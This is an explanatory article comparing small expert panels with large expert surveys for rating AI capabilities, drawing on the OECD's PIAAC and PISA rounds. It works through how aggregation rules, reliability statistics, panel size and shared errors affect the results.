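# Recruiting and paying a large expert sample to rate AI capabilities, compared with a small expert panel

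## What experts are asked when they rate AI capabilities

An expert rating of AI capabilities is a specialist's judgement of whether current AI systems can do a given task, usually expressed as a yes, a no or a percentage. Governments and international bodies use these ratings to find out which human skills AI can already match when no direct test gives the answer. Some organisers use a small panel of about 5 to 15 experts, who rate the tasks and discuss their ratings. Others survey a large sample, from dozens to thousands of experts, who each answer alone.

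The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental organisation that also runs large international tests of students and adults, has tried both a small panel and a larger sample. In 2022 its AI and the Future of Skills project put school science questions to 12 experts who already worked with it and to 33 new ones. The ratings describe the AI of 2022 and are out of date, but what the OECD learned about asking experts still applies to anyone planning such an exercise.

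### Why ask experts when benchmarks exist

AI researchers already test systems directly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks on which developers score their systems. The field has thousands of them. In the OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 2* (2023), Baret, Révai and colleagues explain why the project still began with experts. Most benchmarks measure one narrow task, and nobody had combined the results into broader areas that an education ministry could use. Some skills that matter for people had no benchmark, and existing benchmarks often lacked a human score for comparison.

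The OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* (2025) repeats these complaints from the early rounds. It argues that benchmark scores alone mean little to outsiders, and that even AI researchers cannot easily tell how a score relates to performance in real situations. Language and vision have decades of benchmarks, but social interaction and creativity lack formal tests, so the OECD still relies on expert judgement for those areas.

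Much of what experts know about AI comes from benchmarks. Baret and colleagues noticed that their experts kept citing benchmark results to justify their ratings, and the project later began collecting such results itself. Where a good benchmark covers the exact skill being rated, surveying experts seems to be an indirect way to get the same information. For other skills, experts have to extrapolate from tasks that researchers have tested, so the quality of a rating depends on the expert as well as on the published evidence.

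### The tests and the rounds

The OECD took its questions from two tests written for people. The first is the Survey of Adult Skills (PIAAC), which measures the literacy, numeracy and computer problem solving of adults aged 16 to 65. Its 57 literacy questions use everyday texts such as job postings and e-mails, and its 56 numeracy questions involve budgets, graphs, tables and maps. The second is the Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA), which tests 15-year-olds in reading, mathematics and science. The project used 20 published PISA science questions, mostly in text form.

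Tests such as PIAAC are convenient for rating AI, as the OECD points out. An organiser can show the same concrete questions to different experts in different years. The questions range from easy to hard, and human results are available for comparison. About 250 000 adults took PIAAC in its first cycle, between 2011 and 2018. The test designers place people and questions on one scale, so that an adult in the middle of a given level solves about 67% of the questions at that level. AI can then be described as "roughly like an adult at Level 3".

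The project grew out of a May 2016 pilot that the economist Stuart Elliott organised and wrote up in the OECD's *Computers and the Future of Skill Demand*. The Russell Sage Foundation's *Comparing the Skill Levels of Computers with the Skills Possessed By Adults* lists an award of USD 26 740 for an expert meeting. Three further rounds followed the pilot, the last in two parts.

| Round | Who rated | Questions | Answer options | Contact among experts |
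|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 11 experts | PIAAC literacy, numeracy, problem solving | Yes, Maybe, No | Two-day meeting |
| 2021 | 11 experts, 6 of them from the pilot | PIAAC literacy and numeracy | 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, or Don't know | E-mail during the survey, then a four-hour online meeting |
| September 2022 | 4 experts in mathematical reasoning | PIAAC numeracy | As in 2021 | Online meeting after the survey |
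| 2022, core experts | 12 computer scientists from the project's standing group | PISA science | As in 2021 | Online meeting after the survey |
| 2022, new experts | 18 experienced computer scientists and 15 graduate students | PISA science | Any value from 0 to 100% | None |

The OECD added the four mathematics specialists because the 2021 panel had split into two camps over numeracy.

### One rating, step by step

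One PIAAC numeracy question shows a picture of packaged bottles and asks the test taker to count them. An expert in the 2021 round saw this question a week before the survey opened, then had two weeks to rate it and 112 others. Nobody had built an AI system for PIAAC, so the expert had to imagine one. The OECD's *Methodology for assessing AI capabilities using the Survey of Adult Skills (PIAAC)* describes the organisers' limits on that system. It could use only "current" techniques, meaning those already covered in the research literature, and a development team would have one year and USD 1 million to adapt them. The same system had to handle the whole numeracy test, including reading graphs and tables as well as counting bottles.

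The expert then answered the question "How confident are you that AI technology can carry out this task?" The options ran from "0% – No, AI cannot do it" through "50% – Maybe" to "100% – Yes, AI can do it", with a separate "Don't know" option. A text box for the expert's reasons followed.

After the 2021 round, the experts asked for changes. They considered USD 1 million too little, so the OECD replaced it with an effort on the scale of a major commercial AI project. It also let experts assume a different answer format when the original one, such as clicking on the screen, would trip up a machine for trivial reasons. A harder problem was that some experts had imagined one general system, while others had imagined a separate narrow tool for each type of question, which made success look easier. In later rounds, experts therefore received example questions and a description of what the test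 measures, and had to sketch a single system for the whole test before rating anything. According to Baret and colleagues, the new question was "How confident are you that your AI system could carry out this task?"

The percentage scale was meant to fix an ambiguity from 2016, when some experts used "Maybe" for real uncertainty and others used it for a weak yes. On the newer scale, 25% means that AI probably cannot do the task, and 50% means that the expert cannot tell. Because one number expresses both a view of AI and the expert's certainty about that view, the two can be confused. For example, an expert may choose 50% because they feel sure that a system would succeed on half of its attempts, or because they have no idea whether it could do the task.

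The OECD used two rules to combine individual ratings into a result for a whole test. The majority rule counts ratings of 75% and 100% as yes and 0% and 25% as no, then classes each question as solvable or not by the answer most experts gave. It drops questions without a majority. The result is the share of questions that AI can solve, which can be compared with a human score. The average rule takes the mean rating for each question and then the mean across all questions. It uses every rating, but the result is an average level of confidence, which has no human equivalent.

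The choice of rule can change the result a great deal. Suppose five experts rate their confidence that AI can solve a question at 100, 75, 75, 25 and 0%. Three say yes, so the question counts as solvable under the majority rule, while the average is 55%. If every question in the test drew those answers, the result would be 100% of the test solved under the majority rule and 55% confidence under the average rule. The OECD used the majority rule for PIAAC and the average rule for PISA, so its 80% for literacy in 2021 and its 61% for science in 2022 measure different things.

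### Rating the present and forecasting the future

Whether AI can answer a question now is a matter of fact, even if nobody has tested it. Baret and colleagues stress that this separates their task from much other work with experts, which asks for forecasts. They write that current capabilities "should be knowable", but that the knowledge is technical, scattered and quickly out of date. A forecast has no correct answer yet, and experts who know the same facts can reasonably disagree about it.

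The OECD also asked for forecasts, in separate questions. In the pilot, it asked about AI ten years ahead. In the 2021 round, it shortened this to five years because researchers regularly make three-to-five-year projections in grant applications. The OECD's *Is Education Losing the Race with Technology?* reports that the panel expected AI to solve the entire literacy and numeracy tests by 2026.

Experts who rate what an imaginary team could do with a year of preparation have to decide whether to count the field's progress during that year. The OECD reports that the four mathematics specialists in 2022 agreed that AI could not yet solve the numeracy test but soon would, and that some rated its present state while others included advances they expected within the year. Some of their apparent disagreement about AI therefore came from rating it at different dates. For its newer indicators, the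 OECD describes only capabilities demonstrated in the literature, and it has planned separate work on possible breakthroughs.

### Discussion, arithmetic and the Delphi method

Expert knowledge elicitation, the study of how to question experts, has two ways of combining many opinions into one. In behavioural aggregation, the experts talk until they reach a group judgement. In mathematical aggregation, they never interact, and the organiser combines their separate answers with a formula, usually a plain average.

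Discussion lets people share what they know and defer to those who know more about a topic. According to Baret and colleagues, a badly run discussion can also push a group towards extreme positions, overconfidence or conformity. Averaging the experts' answers avoids those social pressures but gives a specialist and a near-outsider equal weight. Some methods first test the experts on other questions and give more weight to those who do well, but valid weights are hard to obtain and the testing may alienate the experts.

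A discussion in which everyone is heard can include only a few people and needs a skilled facilitator. The OECD's standing group had 10 to 15 members. Averaging separate ratings works with any number of people, and more people make the average more reliable because their random errors cancel out. Complex questions and experts from mixed backgrounds favour discussion, while a long questionnaire favours averaging, and the OECD had all three.

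The Delphi method falls between the extremes. Experts answer a survey anonymously and separately, a facilitator sends them a summary of the group's answers, and they answer again until they reach consensus. The OECD added discussion to this method. In 2021, each expert received a sheet comparing their own ratings with the group average, and the meeting then focused on the questions they disagreed on most. The reasoning was that no single expert can follow every new system, and one participant may know of a result that settles a question for everyone.

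After the meeting, the experts could return to the survey and change their answers. The OECD reports that none of the 11 did, although Baret and colleagues recall that experts often said in meetings how they would now change a rating. The published percentages for that round therefore come from answers given before the group discussion. The core experts in the PISA round also rated first and met afterwards. Unlike the new experts, they had long contact with the project and saw the questions early, but their numbers were also largely calculated by applying a formula to individual answers. This limits what comparing the two groups can show about the effect of discussion.

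### Agreement, reliability and validity

Agreement, reliability and validity are easy to confuse. Agreement is how close the ratings from one group of experts are to each other. Reliability is how similar the overall rating would be if it came from other experts of the same kind. Validity is how closely the rating matches what AI systems can do.

Suppose that current AI can solve a question, but five experts rate it at 20, 20, 25, 25 and 30%. Their ratings agree closely, and they are also reliable if another five experts from the same field would give similar answers. The ratings are still wrong, perhaps because all the experts missed the same recent system.

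Only evidence from outside the group can expose such an error. In 2023 the OECD compared its ratings with the answers of GPT-3.5, the language model behind the first version of ChatGPT, on 16 of the PISA science questions. Experts who called a question impossible were wrong if an ordinary model solves it, but those who called a question solvable may still have been right if the model fails, since they were rating a system adapted to the test.

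The experts gave AI the lowest rating on the question about counting bottles because the packaging hides many of the bottles from a machine, though the counting itself would have been easy. The rating may have been correct for that question, but it is misleading as a measure of numeracy because the difficulty was in recognising objects. People take that ability for granted, so a test written for people does not measure it separately.

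The OECD lacked outside evidence for most questions, so it also looked for signs of quality in the ratings themselves. It treated wide disagreement as a sign of poor reliability and frequent uncertainty as a sign of poor validity. Uncertainty is a weak sign, because experts can be certain and wrong. In the 2021 numeracy round, experts split into two opposed camps, yet that round had the smallest share of questions with many uncertain answers. Disagreement is a sign of poor reliability in a small panel, but it may not be in a large sample. Suppose half of a field would rate a question at 0% and the other half at 100%. A panel of five random members would report an average of 20% or less, or 80% or more, in over a third of cases. A random sample of 400 would report an average within about 5 points of 50% about 95% of the time, even though its members agree no better than the five did.

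## How the number of experts affects the reliability of a rating

Each additional expert makes an average rating more reliable, but by less than the one before. Libby and Glass (2010) observe in *The Calculus of Committee Composition* that earlier research on evaluation concentrated on how to combine judgements, although the number of judges also matters. An organiser can estimate the effect of adding experts with two short formulas, both of which assume that experts' errors are independent. Experts who have read the same papers tend to make some of the same errors, so the formulas give an upper limit on how much extra experts can improve reliability.

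### The standard error of an average

Yaniv (2012) treats a judgement as the sum of the truth, a constant bias and a random error. For example, if the correct rating for a test were 60%, an expert who answers 52% might be 5 points too low because they always underestimate AI, and another 3 points too low by chance. Averaging the experts' ratings reduces only the random error and leaves any bias the experts share.

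The calculation starts from the standard deviation (SD), which describes how far a typical expert's rating lies from the average of all experts. Its square is the variance. When errors are independent, their variances add up, so the sum of n ratings has n times the variance of one rating. Dividing that sum by n gives the average, and it divides the variance by n squared. What remains is the original variance divided by n, and its square root is the standard error:

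standard error = SD / √n

The standard error measures how far a panel's average rating typically lies from the average for all experts of the same kind. If experts' overall ratings of AI on a test have a standard deviation of 16 points, the standard error is 4.6 points for 12 experts, 2.8 for 33 and 1.6 for 100. About 95% of panel averages would fall within two standard errors of that overall average, or roughly 9, 6 and 3 points for these three panel sizes.

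The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of experts, so halving it takes four times as many experts. In the same example, adding a sixth expert to a panel of five lowers the standard error by 0.6 points, while adding a 34th to a panel of 33 lowers it by 0.04.

Comparing two averages requires more experts than reporting one, because both averages contain error. If 12 experts rate AI this year and a different 12 rate it next year, the difference between the two results has a standard error of 6.5 points. The organiser could not distinguish a rise of less than about 13 points from chance. With two separate samples of 100, the threshold falls to about 4.5 points. Asking the same people both times also helps, because a habitually pessimistic expert lowers both results by a similar amount.

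The 16-point spread in this example is for experts' averages over a whole test. The spread on a single question is usually much wider, because some experts answer 0% and others 100%. If the SD for one question is 35 points, the standard error is about 10 points with 12 experts and 3.5 points with 100. A panel can therefore be large enough to give a useful figure for the whole test but too small to show which questions are hard for AI.

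### From one expert's reliability to a panel's

To tell hard questions from easy ones, an organiser needs ratings that vary more because of the questions than because of who gave them. Single-rater reliability, or r, measures this for one expert. Statisticians also call it the intraclass correlation:

r = variance between questions / (variance between questions + variance between raters)

Suppose the whole field's average rating varies from question to question with an SD of 20 points (a variance of 400), and a single expert's ratings differ from those averages with an SD of 40 points (a variance of 1 600). Then r is 400 / (400 + 1 600), or 0.2, so only a fifth of the variation in that expert's ratings reflects real differences between the questions.

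Averaging five experts divides the rater variance by five, to 320, and leaves the question variance at 400. The reliability of the average is 400 / 720, or 0.56. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the same result directly for any number of raters, k:

reliability of the average = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

| Experts rating each question | Standard error if the SD is 16 points | Reliability if r = 0.2 | Reliability if r = 0.5 |
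|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.2 | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| 12 | 4.6 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| 33 | 2.8 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| 100 | 1.6 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

When the average correlation between two experts' ratings (r) is 0.2, a panel of 12 has a reliability of 0.75. This means that if a second panel of 12 similar experts rated the same questions, the two sets of averages would correlate at about 0.75. A larger sample would make the averages noticeably more reliable. If r is 0.5, a panel of 12 already has a reliability of 0.92, and adding experts would improve it only slightly.

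The value of r depends on the questions as well as the experts. If an organiser removes the easiest and hardest questions from a test, the remaining ones differ less in difficulty, and r falls even though the experts are no worse at rating. The r from one test may therefore be a poor estimate of r on another.

Organisers also have to decide whether an expert's general tendency to rate high or low counts as error. If one expert rates every question 20 points lower than another, the two still rank the questions in the same order. One version of the intraclass correlation ignores this gap, which is suitable for finding out which questions are hardest. A stricter version counts the gap as disagreement, and organisers need it if they want to publish the ratings themselves, such as "AI scores 60% on this question".

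Rearranging the Spearman-Brown formula gives the number of raters for a target reliability, R:

k = R(1 − r) / (r(1 − R))

| Single-rater reliability | Raters needed for 0.80 | Raters needed for 0.90 | Raters needed for 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 16 | 36 | 76 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 21 | 45 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 9 | 19 |

Raising the reliability of a rating from 0.90 to 0.95 requires roughly twice as many experts per question. If each expert answers only a quarter of a long questionnaire, an organiser who needs 36 ratings of every question has to recruit 144 people.

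An organiser can estimate r in a pilot with a few experts and use the formula to plan the full survey. *Averaging Multiple Judges to Improve Validity* (1990) reports a similar approach for clinical research, in which a simple equation very accurately predicted how the validity of an average rating changes with the number of judges.

### Agreement in two recent studies of AI

Two recent studies that asked experts to judge AI report a different statistic, Krippendorff's alpha. It compares the disagreement between people who rated the same item with the disagreement expected if ratings had no connection to the items:

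alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 when experts agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no better than chance. Suppose two experts rate three tasks on a scale from 1 to 5. They give the first task 1 and 2, the second 3 and 3, and the third 5 and 4. The squared differences between their ratings of each task are 1, 0 and 1, which average 0.67. Across all pairs of the six ratings, including pairs from different tasks, the average is 4. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.67/4, or 0.83.

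Alpha can stand in for r if the ratings are numbers on a scale, the calculation uses squared differences as above, and the experts answered independently. Under these conditions, alpha is almost equal to the stricter version of the intraclass correlation for a single rater. The panel's average is more reliable than alpha indicates.

Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) recruited 52 researchers and industry practitioners for *Future of Work with AI Agents*. All had worked on AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools. The experts rated on a five-point scale how far the AI of early 2025 could automate 844 work tasks, such as analysing financial statements to judge the risk of a loan. Alpha was 0.539 for these ratings and 0.511 for a second set, about how much human involvement each task required.

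Although 52 experts took part, some tasks had only two raters. If a single rating has a reliability of 0.539, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the average of two ratings a reliability of 0.70. Reaching 0.9 would take eight raters per task. The database is therefore more dependable for broad patterns across hundreds of tasks, where individual errors partly cancel out, than for any single task.

Even 0.70 may be too high, because Shao and colleagues used additional reviews to keep the SD of each task's ratings at 1 or below. With two raters, that limit means the ratings can differ by at most two points, or by one point if the SD is calculated with the sample formula, which divides by n − 1. If they calculated alpha after those reviews, it overstates how well the experts would have agreed on their own. If the true r were 0.3, for example, two ratings would have a reliability of only 0.46, and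 a reliability of 0.9 would take 21 raters per task.

The second study shows how a large group can produce a stable result from judgements that often conflict. *Ideation Arena* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) had 105 computer science researchers compare research proposals written by AI systems. In each comparison, a researcher saw two proposals without knowing which systems had written them, and could pick a winner, declare a tie or reject both. At least two researchers judged each of 3 888 comparisons. Alpha was between 0.59 and 0.61 on all five criteria, which included novelty and feasibility, but the researchers agreed on overall quality only 56.8% of the time. Alpha probably looks better than the raw agreement because the study counted ties as half a vote for each side, which makes a tie against a win a smaller disagreement than a win against a loss.

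The Spearman-Brown formula suits ratings on a scale better than votes between two proposals, which produced the alpha of 0.60. The published result is also a ranking of 24 systems, each of which took part in roughly 500 comparisons. To test the ranking's stability, Chen and colleagues drew half of the researchers at random, recalculated the ranking and repeated this 200 times. On average, the new rankings correlated with the original at 0.98.

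That figure overstates how well two separate panels would agree, because each half-panel's votes also counted towards the full ranking. If the scores behave like plain averages, a correlation of 0.98 between half and whole corresponds to about 0.92 between two halves with no members in common, which is still high. Around 50 researchers were enough to rank the systems consistently because each system's position was based on hundreds of votes, whereas the result for each work task in the study by Shao and colleagues could be based on two.

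### The evidence behind recommended panel sizes

Published advice on expert panels usually gives a range of numbers without a calculation. Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, recommend 5 to 20 experts for a Delphi study. They take this range from forecasting researcher J. Scott Armstrong's 1985 suggestion for groups in general, and they acknowledge that no firm rule exists. They cite two experiments on the size of Delphi panels. Brockhoff (1975) compared panels of 5, 7, 9 and 11, and Boje and Murnighan (1982) compared panels of 3, 7 and 11. Neither found a clear difference in accuracy.

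These experiments suggest that an organiser loses little by using 7 people instead of 11, but they provide no evidence about panels of 30 or 100. Rowe and Wright argue against larger panels mainly for practical reasons, because more members take more time and money and detailed feedback is easier to manage in a small group. These burdens are much smaller in a survey whose participants never exchange arguments.

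The idea that a few judges are enough has two other sources, both from 1978. Hogarth built a mathematical model in which, according to *The Wisdom of Small Crowds* (Mannes, Soll and Larrick, 2012), the quality of an averaged judgement depends on how much the judges know and how independent their errors are. Rowe and Wright conclude from the model that groups stop improving beyond a certain size. Such a limit must come from errors that the judges share, because with fully independent errors the standard error would keep shrinking as more judges were added. Libby and Blashfield studied forecasts by individuals and, according to Mannes and colleagues, found that most of the benefit of averaging came from the first three judges.

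In *Aggregating Subjective Forecasts*, Ashton and Ashton (1985) asked 13 executives, managers and sales staff at the publisher Time, Inc. to forecast how many advertising pages *Time* magazine had sold in each of 14 past years. Each person made 42 forecasts from the same five figures, without knowing which year the figures described. Ashton and Ashton then averaged the forecasts within every possible group of the 13 people.

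| People in the group | Average error | Error of the best group | Error of the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.52% | 3.85% | 20.24% |
| 2 | 8.89% | 3.79% | 17.46% |
| 3 | 8.23% | 3.81% | 14.92% |
| 5 | 7.69% | 3.94% | 12.61% |
| 8 | 7.38% | 4.73% | 10.40% |
| 13 | 7.19% | 7.19% | 7.19% |

Two people were enough to achieve about half of the total improvement, and five were enough for 85%. If the errors had been independent, with no common bias, the average error of 13 people would have been about 2.9%, so most of the remaining error was shared.

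The last column gives a reason to recruit more than five experts, since an organiser recruits only one panel and cannot know whether it is a good one. The worst group of five had an error of 12.61%, higher than the average for a single person, while the worst group of eight did slightly better than that average. Part of this improvement is automatic, because large groups drawn from only 13 people share most of their members. Even so, a larger panel protects against an unlucky choice of experts, a benefit that the average error does not show.

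Mannes and colleagues argue for selecting a small group carefully. In about 31 700 estimates from laboratory studies and 28 000 forecasts by professional economists, averaging the three to six people with the best past records was generally as accurate as averaging everyone, and sometimes more so. Relying on the single best person was worse. In one example they give, the most accurate economist on a panel of about 50 in late 2005 ranked 34th for economic growth and 32nd for inflation in the next half-year.

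This method needs a record of each expert's past accuracy. Economists build one as official figures come out, but experts who rate AI often lack one. An organiser who instead picks a few experts by reputation can't be sure of the same benefit.

*Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke, 2025) provides the strongest evidence against simply adding people. It studies structured expert judgement, in which experts estimate unknown quantities and also answer test questions with known answers. These panels have 11 experts on average. Cooke compared the averaged estimates of 40 panels, each with at least 10 members, with the true values of 586 quantities. The percentage error did not fall as panels grew, and if anything it rose slightly, but the experts' stated ranges of uncertainty tended to be more accurate in larger panels.

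Cooke attributes the result to extreme errors. His experts estimated quantities with no upper limit, such as the volume of a volcanic eruption, and one averaged estimate was wrong by a factor of about 100 million. If such errors keep occurring, adding experts may not make the average more stable. A rating of AI between 0 and 100% cannot be wrong by more than 100 points, so its SD is at most about 50 points and the standard error shrinks as experts are added. Cooke's advice to look for "better experts not bigger crowds" is therefore less compelling for percentage ratings than for open-ended estimates. He also compared panels that answered different questions, and the larger panels may have had harder subjects.

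Researchers still cite recommended panel sizes without testing them. In *FAIR+S*, Valko, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 27 experts about a framework for sustainable research data and software. They justified this number by citing earlier guidance that panels usually have 10 to 30 members, and that 10 to 15 are enough when the experts are specialised and similar. They did not examine whether 15 or 50 experts would have given a different result.

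The forecasting studies are consistent with the Spearman-Brown formula. If a single rater is fairly reliable, with an r of 0.5, three raters together reach 0.75 and five reach 0.83, so stopping at five is reasonable. If r is 0.2, three raters reach only 0.43. Panel sizes recommended in a field where single judges are reliable will therefore be too small for a field where they are unreliable. An organiser can measure r to find out which case applies.

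### When a majority depends on one vote

Panel size matters even more under the majority rule, which the OECD used for the adult skills test. If six of 11 experts say yes, the question counts fully towards AI's score, but if one of the six changes their mind, it doesn't count at all. Under the average rule, an expert who moves from 75% to 25% changes the result for that question by less than 5 percentage points.

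Close votes are common when a field is divided. If half of all AI researchers would say yes to a question and the organiser picks a panel at random, the chance that a single vote decides the outcome is 63% for a panel of 5, 45% for 11, 27% for 33 and 16% for 101. When the field leans more clearly one way, the result depends less on who is picked, but a small panel can still reach the opposite majority. If 70% of researchers would say yes, the majority says no in 16% of randomly picked panels of 5, 8% of panels of 11 and less than 1% of panels of 33.

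Experts who answer "Maybe" or "Don't know" make the problem worse because they leave fewer people to decide. If four of 11 experts are unsure about a question, four of the remaining seven are enough to decide it.

One expert can also affect many questions at once. Suppose a numeracy test has 56 questions, and ten of them receive six votes for yes and five for no. Under majority rule, replacing an expert who voted yes on all ten with a pessimist who votes no on all ten would lower AI's score by 18 percentage points. If the experts' ratings were averaged instead, and the pessimist gave those questions 25% where the original expert gave 75%, the score would fall by less than 1 point.

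Larger panels make the majority view more stable, but they make it more accurate only if most experts are right. *13 theorems in search of truth*, by Grofman, Owen and Feld, reviews mathematical results on group choices between two options. Condorcet's basic result is that a larger group is right more often when each member is more likely to be right than wrong, and less often when each is more likely to be wrong.

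Most tests probably contain some questions that most experts get right and some that most get wrong. Galesic, Barkoczi and Katsikopoulos find that small groups can outperform both large groups and individuals when they face many easy tasks and a few surprisingly difficult ones, according to the abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *What is optimal group size for solving hard problems?* (2018). Suppose that each expert has a 90% chance of being right on seven questions out of ten, and a 40% chance on the other three. One expert gets 75% of the questions right on average. A majority vote of five experts gets 79%, but a majority vote of 33 gets only 74%. Adding experts barely helps on the easy questions, because the majority of five is already right 99% of the time, and it makes the majority more likely to be wrong on the hard ones.

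## Errors that more experts do not remove

Experts who get the same question wrong often do so for the same reason, such as misreading the instructions, and averaging their ratings does not remove the shared error. A large sample can therefore be more reliable than a small panel without being more valid.

### The effective number of experts

The usual standard error shrinks quickly because its formula treats experts' errors as independent. When errors are partly alike, the calculation needs one more quantity, the correlation between two experts' errors, or c. If all experts are equally accurate and every pair has the same c, the average of n experts has this variance:

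variance of the average = SD² × (1 + (n − 1)c) / n

SD here is the standard deviation of one expert's error, measured from the truth. An average of m independent experts would have a variance of SD²/m. Making the two expressions equal and solving for m gives the effective number of experts:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)c)

If c is 0, every expert counts in full. If c is 1, all the experts make the same error and together count as one expert. For values in between, adding experts raises the effective number towards a limit of 1/c.

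| Correlation between errors (c) | 12 experts count as | 33 experts count as | 100 experts count as | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 7.7 | 12.7 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 5.7 | 7.9 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.8 | 3.1 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |

When c is 0.3, going from 12 experts to 33 adds the equivalent of a third of one independent expert. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, studied such limits mathematically, mainly for errors that follow a joint normal distribution. They found that the upper bounds on precision "tend to be remarkably low". A follow-up, *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* (1991), deals with what one more expert adds when their errors correlate with those of the existing group. In the example above, a 13th expert would raise the effective number of experts from 2.79 to 2.83.

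Researchers cannot detect shared error from the ratings alone, because it moves every rating in the same direction and leaves the spread between experts unchanged. For example, if 33 experts' errors have an SD of 20 points and a correlation (c) of 0.3, their ratings would have an SD of about 17 points, and the usual formula would give a standard error of 2.9 points. But the average would typically be about 11 points from the truth.

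It is easy to confuse c with single-rater reliability, r, because both are correlations between two experts. However, r is the correlation between their ratings, while c is the correlation between their errors (each rating minus the right answer). An organiser hopes for a high r, which means that the experts find the same questions easy and the same questions hard, whereas a high c means that they make the same mistakes. An organiser can calculate r from the ratings alone but needs the right answers to calculate c.

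A mistake that experts share can make a panel look more reliable. If no expert on a panel has followed recent work on image recognition, they may all underrate AI on every question with a picture. Their agreement that those questions are hard for AI can raise r, the average correlation between experts' ratings. The Spearman-Brown formula then gives a higher reliability even though the ratings are less accurate. A bias of the same size on every question is even harder to notice, because it does not affect a correlation calculated across questions.

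The forecasts of advertising pages at Time, Inc. allow a rough estimate of c, because Ashton and Ashton knew the true figures. Individual forecasts were wrong by 10.52% on average, and the averaged forecast of all 13 people was wrong by 7.19%. If errors shrink as the formula predicts, c was about 0.42, counting any bias common to all 13 as shared error. Averaging the 13 forecasts was then about as accurate as averaging 2.1 independent ones. The same value of c predicts errors of 7.7% for groups of five and 7.4% for groups of eight, which match the errors Ashton and Ashton found. Even the averaged forecast of an unlimited number of similar colleagues would have been wrong by about 6.8%.

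Those 13 colleagues had worked from the same data. AI researchers from different fields may make errors that are less alike, but an organiser cannot assume this without correct answers to check the experts' ratings against.

### The split over numeracy

In December 2021, the OECD's 11 experts rated AI on 56 numeracy questions from the adult skills test. According to the OECD, five rated AI negatively on almost every question, and four gave mostly positive ratings. In a separate account of its methodology, the OECD counts four experts in each group. The standard deviation of the experts' average ratings was 35.1 points, compared with 22.3 in the 2016 pilot and between 14.5 and 17.3 in the literacy and science assessments.

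The experts were so split that the published result could not be used to measure progress. Many questions had narrow majorities, often of one vote. Under the majority rule, AI appeared to have become worse at numeracy since 2016, by 16 percentage points on questions of medium difficulty (Level 3) and by 35 points on the hardest ones. Yet the panel expressed uncertainty less often than in the other assessments. At least a fifth of the experts gave an uncertain rating on only 18% of the questions, compared with 39 to 54% in the other assessments.

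The experts disagreed mainly because the optimists mostly pictured narrow tools, while the pessimists pictured one general system that could also handle similar questions outside the test. The numeracy test was very open to both interpretations because it mixes graphs, images, tables and maps, whereas the literacy and science questions are mostly text. The experts also said the questions were unlike the theorem proving and word problems that research on AI and mathematics had usually addressed.

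The experts' ratings differed more than their opinions of AI because they had largely been answering two different questions. In discussion, they agreed that narrow tools are easier to build than general systems.

The OECD revised its instructions and asked four specialists in mathematical reasoning to rate AI on the numeracy test in September 2022. One rated AI very low, another fairly low, and two were in the middle. The SD of their ratings was 24.0, but four people are too few to show that the new instructions reduced disagreement. If the true SD were still 35.1 and ratings were normally distributed, four randomly chosen experts would produce an SD of 24.0 or less about 30% of the time.

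The four specialists' meeting was more informative than their ratings. All of them had understood which tasks the imagined system had to handle, so the revised instructions had settled the question of scope. They still differed on whether to count progress expected during the year of preparation. Even the expert with the lowest ratings agreed that AI would probably be able to solve the test within a year. The discussion showed that the specialists held nearly the same view of AI despite giving quite different ratings, but it did not produce a common rating.

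A larger survey would have measured the size of the two camps without settling which system to rate. Suppose 55% of 400 researchers picture a general system and rate AI at 20%, while the other 45% picture narrow tools and rate it at 75%. The average is 45%, which describes neither kind of system. If 60% of respondents picture narrow tools the following year, the average rises to 53% with no change in AI. With 400 respondents in each year, that rise would be statistically significant, and the organiser could report it as progress.

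An organiser who knows about an ambiguity can ask survey respondents which system they had in mind and publish two averages, but discovering the ambiguity is harder. The OECD learned about the two readings partly from the group discussion and partly from the reasons that experts typed under each question. A large survey can also collect reasons, but 400 people explaining 56 ratings each would produce 22 400 comments, and the organiser could not easily ask respondents what they meant.

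### A misreading that surfaced after the workshop

A more recent study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), found a misunderstanding among its experts in time to remove their answers. The study asked cybersecurity experts how likely a criminal group would be to create malware with a language model's help, given a 25% chance of success without it. The experts saw five hacking puzzles from Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, in order of difficulty. For each one, they had to assume that it was the hardest puzzle the model could solve.

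The online workshop lasted two hours. Experts worked in two groups and had 15 minutes per puzzle. They read the material and made a first estimate alone, discussed it for five minutes, and then gave a second estimate. Murray and colleagues invited 20 people, of whom seven answered all the questions. They excluded two of the seven because conversations after the workshop confirmed that both had misread the question.

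A survey that ended when the experts submitted their answers could have kept both sets, and adding respondents would not have fixed the problem. If the same share of a 100-person sample misread the question, about 29 mistaken answers would enter the average, and the small standard error would make the result look dependable. Discussing the questions with a few experts before a survey can catch some misreadings, though the five-minute discussions in this workshop did not prevent this one.

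The workshop also illustrates how discussion may make experts' errors more alike. After discussing the easiest puzzle, the two groups' estimates averaged 28% and 27%. On the hardest puzzle, the three people still answering in Group A gave 70%, 70% and 75%, while the two in Group B both gave 38%. Group A had come to see the harder puzzles as close to real malware development, and so thought a model that solved them would greatly help criminals with limited skills. Group B thought isolated puzzles had little to do with the messier work of a real attack. One of its members wrote that the discussion had persuaded them to think less about a puzzle's difficulty and more about its resemblance to a real network.

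The members may have differed before they met, and groups this small are weak evidence of what caused the gap. But an organiser who ran only one group would have reported either 72% or 38% for the hardest puzzle, and would have seen close agreement either way. The five experts gave something closer to two independent opinions than five.

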